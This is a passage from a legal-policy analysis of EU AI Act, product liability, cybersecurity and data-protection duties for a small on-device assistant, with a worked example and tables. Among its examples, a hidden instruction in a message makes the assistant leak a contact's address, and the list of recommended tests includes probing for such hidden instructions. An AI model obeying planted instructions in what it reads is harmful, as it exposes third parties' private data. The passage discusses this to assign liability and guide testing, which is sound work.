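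Suppose an employer buys the applicant-ranking software from the previous section and fine-tunes it on its own past hiring decisions. The change is a substantial modification if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the software's compliance and it either affects that compliance or changes the software's purpose. The model could easily learn old prejudices from those decisions, so the employer may well become the provider. If the original provider had offered this fine-tuning as a feature and assessed it in advance, the employer would probably remain a deployer.

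A change of purpose is harder to identify, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the one its provider intends. A recruiter who deploys the system cannot change what the provider intended, yet Article 25 includes deployers among those who can change the purpose. A sensible reading would distinguish occasional misuse from established practice. A recruiter who once pastes five CVs into a general assistant and asks for the best one is misusing it. The Act defines misuse separately, and the definition would hardly be necessary if every misuse created a new provider. But an agency that instructs all its recruiters to rank applicants this way has given the assistant a new purpose.

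The Commission may settle some of this. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* that the Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, was planning separate guidance on the duties of the different companies in the supply chain. The guidance could still arrive before those duties apply, because the Omnibus postponed Article 25 along with the other high-risk rules.

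When someone else takes over as provider, the original provider must give them adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The Omnibus added these details. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

The software company could therefore avoid the duty with a clear statement in its terms. If the agency ranked applicants with the assistant anyway, it would have a provider's full duties and no right to the software company's help. That is fair to an agency that ignored a warning, but it does not protect the applicants, who would depend on an assessment by a company that did not build the system. A statement in the terms would not help a software company that advertised the assistant for choosing staff, because the assistant would already be high-risk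 and the agency would not have changed the purpose.

A separate rule covers high-risk AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products. If a toy maker sells a toy with such a component under its own name, the toy maker is the provider, even if another company wrote the software.

### Suppliers and open licences

Article 25 also requires the written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank report, observes that supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's fixed roles, and that this requirement extends to suppliers outside those roles. The requirement could therefore apply to Google if a company used FunctionGemma to rank job applicants, even though Google would not be a provider.

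Suppliers of openly licensed components other than GPAI models are exempt from the agreement requirement. The exemption probably covers a small non-GPAI model, although the Omnibus left some doubt. It added "AI model" alongside "components" to the list of things that require an agreement, but not to the exemption, which could imply that a model is no longer a component. However, the exemption expressly excludes GPAI models, which would be unnecessary if no model were a component. Google would still need a licence that qualifies as free and open-source, and restrictions on how people may use the model could put that in question.

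The exemption is reasonable for developers who publish a model and never learn who downloads it. They could not negotiate with every user, and many would stop publishing if the law required it. But the exemption leaves the company building the high-risk product to meet the same requirements with less help.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four open-source exemptions in the Act. One covers components, two cover providers of GPAI models, as described earlier, and one covers whole AI systems. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the last "surprisingly limited". Publishing the assistant's code would not exempt the software company, because the assistant interacts with people and so falls under the transparency rules in Article 50. An open-source program that sorted photos in the background might qualify, but its provider would have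 few duties even without the exemption.

### What the software company has to test

Integrators can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) if a GPAI model's provider does not give them the information it owes them. A company that builds on a narrow model has no grounds for such a complaint unless it can show that the model qualifies as a GPAI model.

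Even the information that GPAI providers owe would not answer an app maker's most practical questions. The minimum contents, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, start with a general description of the model and include matters such as its architecture, input formats and training data, but not how often it picks the wrong function. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that these disclosures are not detailed enough for companies to oversee agents properly. Google already publishes test results and a fine-tuning guide for FunctionGemma, so an app maker using that model loses the legal right to information more than the information itself.

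Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's provider must obtain the GPAI model's documentation and take the known limitations into account in its own risk management. With FunctionGemma there may be no such documentation to obtain. The company that ranks applicants would still have to manage the risks, so it would need to discover the limitations itself. The AI Act does not require the maker of the example assistant to do so, but a careful company would. The failures described earlier suggest that it should test:

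- whether the model chooses correctly from the product's own list of functions;
- whether names, amounts and dates are right;
- how often the model calls a function when it should do nothing;
- whether instructions hidden in a message or web page can trigger a call;
- how well the product handles its users' languages, accents and transcription errors;
- whether the compressed model on the phone behaves like the version tested on a computer;
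- whether the confirmation screens and blocks work when the model is wrong.

Ruling out rare errors takes many tests. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent tests all succeeding is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one payment in a hundred goes to the wrong person, the company needs about 300 tests without an error. For one in a thousand, it needs about 3,000. At the 13 seconds per turn that Rezagholizadeh and Samiee measured on a phone, 3,000 tests would take about 11 hours, which is manageable even for a small company. Writing 3,000 requests that resemble what users will say would be harder.

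### Who can prevent the accident

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem", in which several companies shape what an agent does but none fully understands or answers for the risk. They are most concerned about the companies that make an agent's tools, because the Act treats these companies as providers of neither GPAI models nor AI systems, and relies mainly on contracts to make them share information. Their analysis focuses on high-risk agents built on the most advanced models, whose developers do have duties. Even the developer of the example assistant's model is in the same position as the toolmakers, so the gap in information duties is wider than the one Gardhouse and colleagues describe.

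Control is much less divided. Speech-recognition software, FunctionGemma and a payment service may all have played a part in sending £50 to the wrong Sam, but the software company chose all three. Its code also runs between the model's output and the payment, so it could add a confirmation screen without Google's help. Gardhouse and colleagues are right that companies need the practical means to monitor and override an agent. The software company can already override this one, though it may see little of what happens on its users' phones.

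Nannini and colleagues also give the agent's provider the central job. They argue that the provider should begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. That would be a large project for an office agent connected to dozens of systems, but the example assistant has only ten functions, even after the update, so its inventory might fit on a page. A thorough inventory would include the people in the owner's address book, and might have led the company to consider Anna before the leak.

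They also argue that limits on an agent should be built into the software around the model, because the model may not follow an instruction such as "do not delete files". For example, an agent that only summarises emails should have no access to functions that send or delete them. The example assistant needs to send emails, so its maker would need other limits, such as opening a draft for the user to send. This advice suits small models particularly well because they often choose the wrong function. But Nannini and colleagues derive it from the Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, so the Act does not oblige the maker of the example assistant to follow it.

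### Brussels or a national authority

The AI Office supervises GPAI models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, after the Omnibus the AI Office has sole responsibility for systems built on a GPAI model when the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system.

| Product | Likely supervisor |
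|---|---|
| The software company's assistant, built on FunctionGemma | National authority |
| The same assistant, rebuilt on a GPAI model from Google | National authority |
| Google's own assistant, built on a model that is not a GPAI model | National authority |
| Google's own assistant, built on one of its GPAI models | AI Office, unless an exception applies |
| An assistant integrated into a very large online platform | AI Office, whatever the model |

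A model's classification normally makes no difference to who supervises an independent app maker's product, but it matters when one company makes both the model and the app. Suppose two companies each train a model with 600 million parameters and build identical assistants. One trains on 36 trillion tokens, like the Commission's Model C, and passes the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The other trains on 20 trillion, which takes about 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and stays below it. If both models are classified as their compute suggests, the AI Office supervises the first assistant and national authorities supervise the second.

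The exceptions cover critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions, and AI systems "related to" products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. One of those laws covers radio equipment, which includes phones, so national authorities might supervise an assistant that Google builds into a phone even if it uses a GPAI model. Read broadly, the exception could cover every app that runs on a phone, leaving the AI Office with little to supervise there. The Omnibus explains the exceptions mainly by the need to preserve specialist supervision of particular sectors, so it makes more sense to limit this one to AI that is part of the regulated product.

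The rule on very large platforms covers any AI system, whatever model it uses, that is integrated into an online platform or search engine the EU has designated as very large. That generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission already supervises these platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, and the Omnibus is meant to keep the two kinds of enforcement consistent. A tiny model that drafts replies inside a very large social network's app could therefore come under the AI Office. Google Play and Apple's App Store are also designated platforms, but an app is probably not "integrated into" a store just because people download it there.

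The AI Office's sole responsibility covers a system's provider, and its deployer only if the two belong to the same group. If an employer used a Google recruitment system that fell under the AI Office, a national authority would still supervise the employer. If a national authority suspected Google of breaking the rules, it would have to ask the AI Office to investigate. It could then wait up to four months, a long time for software that may change every few weeks, to hear whether the Office would do so.

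Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that there is enough expertise at either the EU or the national level. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over many tasks, and struggled to match the salaries at other institutions. Member States were still deciding how to organise their own authorities, and a German draft law proposed about 100 positions. The shortage matters less for the example assistant than for a high-risk system, because there are few AI Act duties for an authority to check.

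National authorities have an advantage with small on-device products because they can examine most of the product themselves. They can acquire a copy, install it on a phone and test it, and they have the power to reverse-engineer it. If the model is openly available, they can also test it separately on an ordinary computer. They may need this advantage, because the Act's procedure for obtaining information about a model through the AI Office covers only GPAI models, and only in investigations of high-risk systems.

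An authority that finds a fault in a small model may be unable to have it corrected at the source. Suppose that, once the high-risk rules apply, an authority discovers that FunctionGemma causes the applicant-ranking software to give women lower scores. It can act against the company that sells the software, and that company may have to retrain or replace the model. But if FunctionGemma is not a GPAI model, Google is not an operator for it under the AI Act. Other recruitment products built on the same model could have the same fault, and authorities would have to act against each provider separately.

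## Liability for harm caused by a defective product

People harmed by a faulty product can sue for compensation without waiting for an authority to investigate it. Under product liability law, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a law from 1985, expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies regardless of a model's parameter count, its training compute, or whether the system is high-risk under the AI Act.

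### Where and when the new law applies

The Directive covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text covered only products launched after 9 December, and the old law covered only those launched before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

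EU member states had to pass national laws implementing the Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey of all 27 countries, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and south-eastern Europe, adds Slovakia to the countries that have finished. In late November, it still listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as unfinished. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

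In a country that misses the deadline, claimants will probably have to use the old national law for a while, because a person cannot normally enforce a directive against a private company. Bulgaria's draft would apply the new rules retroactively. The delay should not lead to very different laws, since countries may not be stricter or more lenient than the Directive except where it gives them a choice.

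An app already on sale can come under the new rules through an update. Suppose the software company released the example assistant in summer 2026 with its original seven functions, and adds deletion, payments and contact sharing in January 2027. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification after the start date may bring an older product within the Directive. Unless product safety law has its own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and creates a hazard or increases the risk. The three new functions would probably be a substantial modification, unless the company had planned and assessed them from the start.

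### Software, models and defects

Software is a product under the Directive whether it runs on a phone or a remote server, and whether or not the user pays for it. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, so the software company is the manufacturer of the example assistant. FunctionGemma is a component, a term that covers any tangible or intangible item built into a product.

The Directive does not treat information as a product, and gives the content of e-books and media files and bare source code as examples. The numbers in a model file determine what the assistant does when it runs, though Google might argue that a long list of numbers is also just information. The exclusion is a greater obstacle for someone harmed by a chatbot's bad advice, because the defendant can say that the harm came from the content of the text. An assistant that deletes a file is easier to treat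 as an ordinary faulty product because the assistant itself took the harmful action.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must judge this by what the general public can expect, considering how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and what they will use it with. Because the test concerns safety, an assistant that turns on the flashlight only 85 percent of the time may not be defective, even though it works poorly.

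The same error rate is much harder to defend in an assistant that permanently deletes files without asking. The defect would be the combination of an unreliable model and a missing safeguard. The software company could not fix this by warning users that the assistant makes mistakes, because a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. The company would also be unlikely to succeed by arguing that nobody programmed the assistant to behave that way, since a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

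Claimants cannot prove a defect merely by pointing to a better product, whether a 27-billion-parameter model that might have interpreted the request correctly or an update the following month that adds a confirmation screen. This protects developers who choose a small model for good reasons. But if most assistants require confirmation before deleting anything, people will come to expect it, and a court can take that expectation into account.

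### What damage the Directive covers

The Directive compensates people, not companies, for three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property or its destruction, except for the defective product itself, a product harmed by a defective component that its manufacturer built in or approved, and property that people use only for work;
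- destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes.

A victim who suffers one of these harms can recover all resulting material losses, such as medical costs or lost income. Compensation for non-material losses, such as pain and suffering, depends on national law. The old law excluded small claims for property damage through a €500 threshold, but Wolf Theiss reports that the new national laws are removing it.

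The rules on mixed use are stricter for data than for property. If the self-employed plumber from the previous section uses one phone for work and family, the phone is covered, but a photo she uses for both is not.

Pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not give rise to liability by themselves. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury, damaged property or lost data. Excluding discrimination matters greatly for the applicant-ranking software described earlier, because that software's most likely harm is unfair rejection.

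### The example assistant's three failures

Suppose that the three accidents happen to private users in an EU country that has passed its new law, after the January update.

The deletion of 200 photos is the strongest case for a claim. The Directive expressly treats files deleted from a hard drive as destroyed data, and the claimant can recover the cost of restoring them. If the photos are still in the phone's bin or in a backup, the user can restore them for free and has probably suffered no material loss. If they are permanently lost, the damage still counts in law, but compensation may be very low because family photos have almost no market value. Any compensation for distress depends on national law. Germany's draft left this to the general principles of its civil law, according to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026).

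The wrong payment almost certainly falls outside the Directive, because the user has lost £50 without any injury or damage to property. The money is intact in the wrong Sam's account and the bank's records are accurate, so no property has been destroyed and no data corrupted. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise concludes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. It reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the customer. The user can still ask the recipient to return the money, claim against the software company for breach of contract or carelessness, or ask the bank for a refund. The bank's duty to refund may depend on whether the user counts as having authorised the mistaken payment.

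Anna's case is the most difficult. She can sue even though she never installed the assistant, because the Directive protects anyone a defective product harms. But leaking her address is a privacy infringement, and the Directive covers the destruction of data but not a leak by itself. She would have a claim only if the leak led to damage that the Directive covers, for example if the message's sender came to her home and injured her, or if she developed a medically recognised anxiety disorder. The sender's role would not reduce the software company's liability if the assistant's vulnerability to hidden instructions made it defective.

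Data protection law fits the leak better. Under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can claim for both financial and non-material damage caused by a breach of the regulation. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that a claimant must show damage as well as a breach, but that the damage does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. Anna could therefore claim for distress even if it is not a diagnosable medical condition.

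Anna would also need a defendant. The GDPR places its duties on controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and on processors, who act for them. It exempts individuals acting for purely personal purposes, which probably includes the phone's owner. The software company can argue that it is neither a controller nor a processor, because the address went directly from the owner's phone to the stranger. Anna can reply that the company decided what the assistant would do with contacts, and that the Court has treated companies as joint controllers of data they could not see. The outcome is uncertain. Local processing keeps the owner's data off the company's servers, but it also makes it harder for Anna to hold the company responsible.

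### Proving the claim

The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. This is difficult for someone who knows only that some photos have disappeared. The Directive therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. The court can also require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The company has a similar right to evidence from the claimant, which here could include the phone.

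Courts must presume that a product is defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence that the court has required;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. In complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, and the court will then presume it. The Directive mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to benefit from the rule. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less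 demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the ban on stricter national rules.

If a user asks an assistant to delete Saturday's screenshots and it deletes a week of photos, the malfunction is about as obvious as the Directive's example of an exploding glass bottle. But the user will find it hard to prove what they asked for. Without a recording, the company can suggest that the user asked for the whole week, and an order to disclose evidence does not help if the company never received any data from the phone. The next section discusses the lack of logs.

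One advantage of a small on-device model as evidence is that an expert can install the same version on another phone and repeat the request. This is usually impossible with a server model that the company has since replaced. If the app always chooses the most probable next token, the same input should normally produce the same call. If the app adds randomness, the expert may have to repeat the request many times to estimate how often the model fails.

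### Who has to pay

A victim can sue the manufacturer of the finished product, the manufacturer of a defective component, or both, and each may have to pay the full amount. The other companies in the table are liable only in particular circumstances.

| Possible defendant | When it is liable | In the case of the example assistant |
|---|---|---|
| App maker | Its product is defective, even if the fault is in a component it chose | The main defendant |
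| Model developer | Its model is defective and made the app defective | Possible, but Google would have several defences |
| Phone maker | The phone is defective, including any app presented as part of it | Unlikely for an app that the user chose and downloaded |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | Only if the app has one |
| Distributor | It cannot name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request | Possibly the app store |
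| Online platform | As for a distributor, and the average consumer would think that the platform or a trader under its control provides the product | Unlikely if the store clearly names the app's developer |

A phone maker could be liable for defects in another company's assistant if it advertised the assistant as a feature of the phone. The Directive gives the example of a television presented as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company. The television's manufacturer is liable for defects in the app, along with the app's own manufacturer. Making it technically possible to install an app, or recommending a brand, is not enough to make the manufacturer liable.

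If the software company is outside the EU, victims might struggle to find anyone inside the EU to sue. An app that a foreign developer offers directly may have no importer. The Directive's other fallback is the fulfilment service provider, which handles tasks such as warehousing and packaging that an app does not need. An app store could then be liable if it counts as a distributor, but usually not if it counts only as a platform. Covington notes that Denmark's draft law goes further than the Directive by making distributors liable unless they can show that they were not at fault.

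Google could defend itself as the maker of a component. It recommends fine-tuning FunctionGemma before use and publishes figures showing that it makes mistakes, so an ordinary wrong choice of function may not make the model less safe than an app maker is entitled to expect. Google would also escape liability if it proved that the defect came from the app's design, such as the decision to delete files without confirmation. If the software company's fine-tuning introduced the error, the model was not defective when Google supplied it. A claim against Google would be stronger if the model had a fault that a careful app maker could not reasonably have discovered.

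The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This clearly benefits a volunteer who publishes a small model. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price, or requires personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Google's position is less certain. It might simply publish FunctionGemma for anyone to download, but a company can supply something for free as part of its business, and Google has business reasons to attract developers to its tools. The model's licence would also have to qualify as free and open-source, which is uncertain for the reason given earlier.

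When a company builds an exempt model into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the model. This is sensible because the company earns money from the product and can test the model before connecting it to someone's photos. However, a victim may have only one defendant, which may be a very small company.

A software company cannot use its terms of service to limit what it owes a victim, but companies can divide the cost among themselves. If a small business supplies a model to an app maker, the two can agree that the app maker will not reclaim compensation from the supplier. Covington found that the German and Slovak drafts left out the provision allowing this. Germany's government considered it unnecessary because German contract law already allowed such agreements.

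### Control after the sale

A manufacturer is usually not liable for a defect that arose after the product left its control. But a company can keep changing its software, and under the European Union's Directive, a product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The example assistant may never contact the software company's server, but the company still controls the assistant in this sense if it can send a new version through the app store.

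The company is therefore liable if an update makes a safe product defective. The tests described earlier suggest that this could easily happen when a company retrains its model. A company is also liable if a product is defective because it lacks an update needed for safety, including one that fixes a security weakness. The Directive does not itself require anyone to supply updates, but product security law covers that duty. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the user carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the damage.

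A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Most of the national drafts that Covington examined keep this defence, but Finland's does not. The defence should be of little help to the maker of a small assistant in any country, because researchers have already published evidence of wrong function calls and hidden instructions, and this counts whether or not the company has read it.

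A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the responsible company, but normally loses the right to sue ten years after the product reached the market. A small app company may not last that long. Member states may set up schemes to compensate victims of companies that have become insolvent or closed, but Slovakia's new law does not create one.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

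The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The proposal covered claims based on fault, including claims against businesses that make or use AI. In some cases, courts could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. National law would have determined which kinds of damage were covered, so the directive could have helped people with claims for discrimination or lost money.

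It would have helped users of the example assistant less. Its rules on disclosing evidence covered only high-risk systems. For other systems, a court could presume causation only if it considered causation excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant would still have had to show that the company was at fault.

Claims based on fault remain possible under national law, but without those aids. The user who paid the wrong Sam would have to show that the software company was careless, perhaps because it left out a confirmation screen. Even then, the claim might fail because the loss is purely financial. French law can in principle compensate such a loss when it results from carelessness, while German law generally does not unless there is a contract or a special rule. A contract claim would avoid part of this problem, but Anna has no contract with the company.

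The European Parliament debated in October 2026 whether to revive the proposal. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable in the same way as other manufacturers, while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, argued that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, discussed with Jahangir (2026) how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI product.

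The Socialists and Greens compare AI developers with other manufacturers but overlook how much the new Product Liability Directive already does. Their case is strongest for losses the directive excludes. Kokalari's argument is weak for an ordinary phone assistant, because the AI Act requires little of the assistant's maker and gives people the assistant harms no right to compensation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That framework would not cover a model like FunctionGemma.

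### The United States

American product liability is mainly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing defendants awaiting trial was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it was not tangible. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over her son's suicide after he used a chatbot app. A federal judge in Florida allowed claims about defects in the app's design to proceed, but distinguished them from claims about the ideas in its conversations. She also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

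The Florida judge's distinction helps people harmed by a function call, since a missing confirmation screen is clearly part of an app's design. But American tort law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses from a defective product, so a claim over the wrong payment would face much the same obstacle as in Europe.

Legislators have started to address AI directly. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and give injured people a federal right to sue. The Senate draft described earlier would instead impose a duty of care. Lawmakers proposed other safeguards over the summer and early autumn of 2026, according to Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory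 & Legislative Recap So Far*.

### Whether liability makes advance rules unnecessary

Some people would prefer to leave products like the example assistant to liability law, and they have a good argument. A legislature that sets rules in advance has to predict which uses will be dangerous, whereas a court can look at what a product did. Liability law doesn't need a compute threshold, and a company's costs increase with the harm it causes. The maker of a flashlight app would pay almost nothing, but would risk paying much more if it gave the same model permission to delete files.

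Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm only if enough victims claim, and few people will go to court over €40. Suppose that faulty deletions cost 20,000 people €40 each in a year, a total of €800,000, and that a confirmation screen costing €30,000 would prevent them all. The screen is worth building, but if only one victim in a hundred claims successfully, the company pays €8,000 in compensation and saves money by leaving the screen out. At least 3.75 percent of victims would have to succeed before compensation alone made the screen worthwhile for the company. These figures are invented, and they leave out legal costs and damage to the company's reputation.

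Group claims can help, though the minimum number of claimants varies by country. Wolf Theiss reports that Austria requires at least 50 consumers and the Czech Republic at least 10, all of whom must opt in. Consumers must first discover that the assistant caused their loss and that others have had the same problem, which may be difficult when the errors happen separately on thousands of phones and the company keeps no central record. For misdirected payments, the Directive provides no incentive, however many people join, because it does not cover the loss.

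Compensation also comes after the harm, and it cannot restore a lost photograph of someone who has died or make Anna's address secret again. A large award does little to deter a small company that cannot pay it, or to help the victim. These are reasons to require a few cheap precautions before release, particularly for irreversible actions.

Advance rules would also make defects easier to prove. If the law required assistants to ask before permanently deleting files, a user would only have to show that the assistant had no confirmation screen, and the court would presume that the product was defective. Without such a rule, the user has to persuade the court that people are entitled to expect a confirmation screen.

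## Updates, logs and incident reports for models that run on the device

A company that runs a model on its own server can record every request and function call. When the model runs on a phone, those records exist only if the app makes them, and the company sees them only if the app or the user sends them. Without them, the company behind the example assistant could sell it for a year without learning that it sometimes sends money to the wrong Sam. The company would have to rely on complaints, and few people report problems such as losing some photos to the developer.

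### Replacing a faulty model

The owner of a server can replace a faulty model for everyone at once, but a phone keeps the old model until it installs an update. That may never happen if the phone is full, is too old, or has updates turned off. If one million people use an assistant and 90 percent update within a month, 100,000 still have the faulty version.

The company can prepare for this by having the app check a small settings file every day and switch off any function the file lists. That would work well for payments, which need a connection anyway, but it would not stop the model from deleting photos on an offline phone.

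A developer has less control when the model belongs to someone else. Websites can use the copy of Gemini Nano inside Chrome, but Google decides when to change it. Chrome checks for a new version at startup, downloads the whole model again in the background, and switches over without interrupting users. It also checks daily for small add-on files that specialise the model for tasks such as proofreading. A website's code cannot detect which version it is using. A feature tested in March may therefore run on a different model in April, and the developer has no way to record the change.

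### Security updates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. It has no threshold for model size. The example assistant sends emails, so the Act covers it, and the software company counts as its manufacturer. FunctionGemma is a component, and the company must take due care in choosing and integrating it.

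From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and supply free security updates throughout a support period. That period must last at least five years, unless people will probably use the product for less time. A manufacturer may support only the latest version if users can move to it for free and without buying new hardware. A company whose new model is too big for older phones could not rely on this exception.

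Where technically feasible, manufacturers must also supply security fixes separately from new features. This is hard to do for a model, because retraining can change how it handles every request, as the FunctionGemma tests showed. The block suggested earlier to stop the leak of Anna's address would avoid this problem because it changes only the app's ordinary code.

The EU has kept the Cyber Resilience Act's dates. The Omnibus that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules amends that act and the regulations on aviation and machinery, but not the Cyber Resilience Act. The EU's legal database marks it as changed, but the consolidated text still carries its original publication date of 20 November 2024. Jones Day (2026) gave the same December 2027 date after the Commission published its non-binding guidance in July.

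### What a manufacturer must report

Under the part of the Cyber Resilience Act that already applies, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, including those in products that were on sale before then. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. Reports go to a national computer-security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

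A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. TechTarget, a trade publication, notes that this excludes routine bugs. A company therefore doesn't have to file a report under this heading just because its model picks the wrong Sam.

It is less clear what counts as a severe incident. The definition in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, an unofficial copy, covers incidents that affect a product's ability to protect the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or functions". It does not mention an attacker, so it could arguably cover an assistant that makes 200 photos unavailable by deleting them by mistake. A narrower reading that excludes such mistakes is better, because the recitals describe severe incidents as ones that affect how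 the manufacturer develops, produces or maintains the product, and give the example of an attacker who puts malicious code into the update channel. A company whose update was deleting photos on thousands of phones could still report it voluntarily.

The duty also depends on what the company knows. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a customer complaint or a media report can start the reporting period, but manufacturers do not have to search their older products for problems. A company that learns less about its product therefore has less to report, and the maker of an on-device assistant can remain ignorant without consequence. The 2027 rules partly correct this by requiring regular security tests. Small companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

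Addleshaw Goddard adds that the duty to report continues after the support period ends, but the duty to handle vulnerabilities does not. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page overstates the duty to handle vulnerabilities by describing it as lasting for the product's "full operational lifecycle". The company might one day have to report an attack on an old assistant without having to repair it.

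### Accidents that involve no attacker

The European Union's general product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), has applied to consumer products since December 2024. It requires manufacturers to report accidents in which someone died or suffered serious effects on their health or safety. If they have reason to believe that a product is dangerous, they must also correct it and tell the authorities, even if nobody has been hurt. These duties apply whether or not there was an attack, but they don't cover lost money or photos.

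The product safety regulation defines a product as an "item", so it is not entirely certain that an app sold without a device counts as one. The Cyber Resilience Act suggests that it does, because it applies much of that regulation to products with digital elements, including software, for risks that the Act itself does not cover.

The AI Act's duties are broader but bind only high-risk systems, so they do not apply to the example assistant. A high-risk system must record events automatically. Its provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and professional deployers have a similar duty. The provider must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale. It must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and some widespread incidents.

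Suppose the applicant-ranking software described earlier gives women lower scores. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as serious harm to health, property or the environment. Unlawful discrimination can therefore be reportable even if nobody attacked the software. But if the software runs on the recruiter's laptop, the logs are there too, and the employer controls them. The provider would need an arrangement with its customers to get enough data to notice the pattern. These duties will have no practical effect until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

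For the example assistant, the position is as follows. The last row is the emergency call discussed earlier.

| Failure | Report under the Cyber Resilience Act? | Report under the product safety regulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant deletes 200 photos | Probably not | No |
| Assistant pays the wrong Sam £50 | No | No |
| Hidden instruction makes it send out Anna's address | Yes, once the company has reliable evidence | Only if Anna suffers serious harm as a result |
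| Assistant fails to call an ambulance | No | Yes, if the delay seriously harms the user and the app counts as a product |

Data protection law might also require a report in Anna's case. A controller must tell the data protection authority about a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The software company may or may not be a controller, for the reasons given earlier.

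The leak of Anna's address is the most likely of the original three failures to be reported to an authority, but the company has to find out about it first. The user may not know that the assistant sent anything, and Anna may not know how the stranger got her address. The wrong payment is easier to notice, but nobody has to report it to an authority, even if the same error affects thousands of people.

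### The model that Chrome installed by itself

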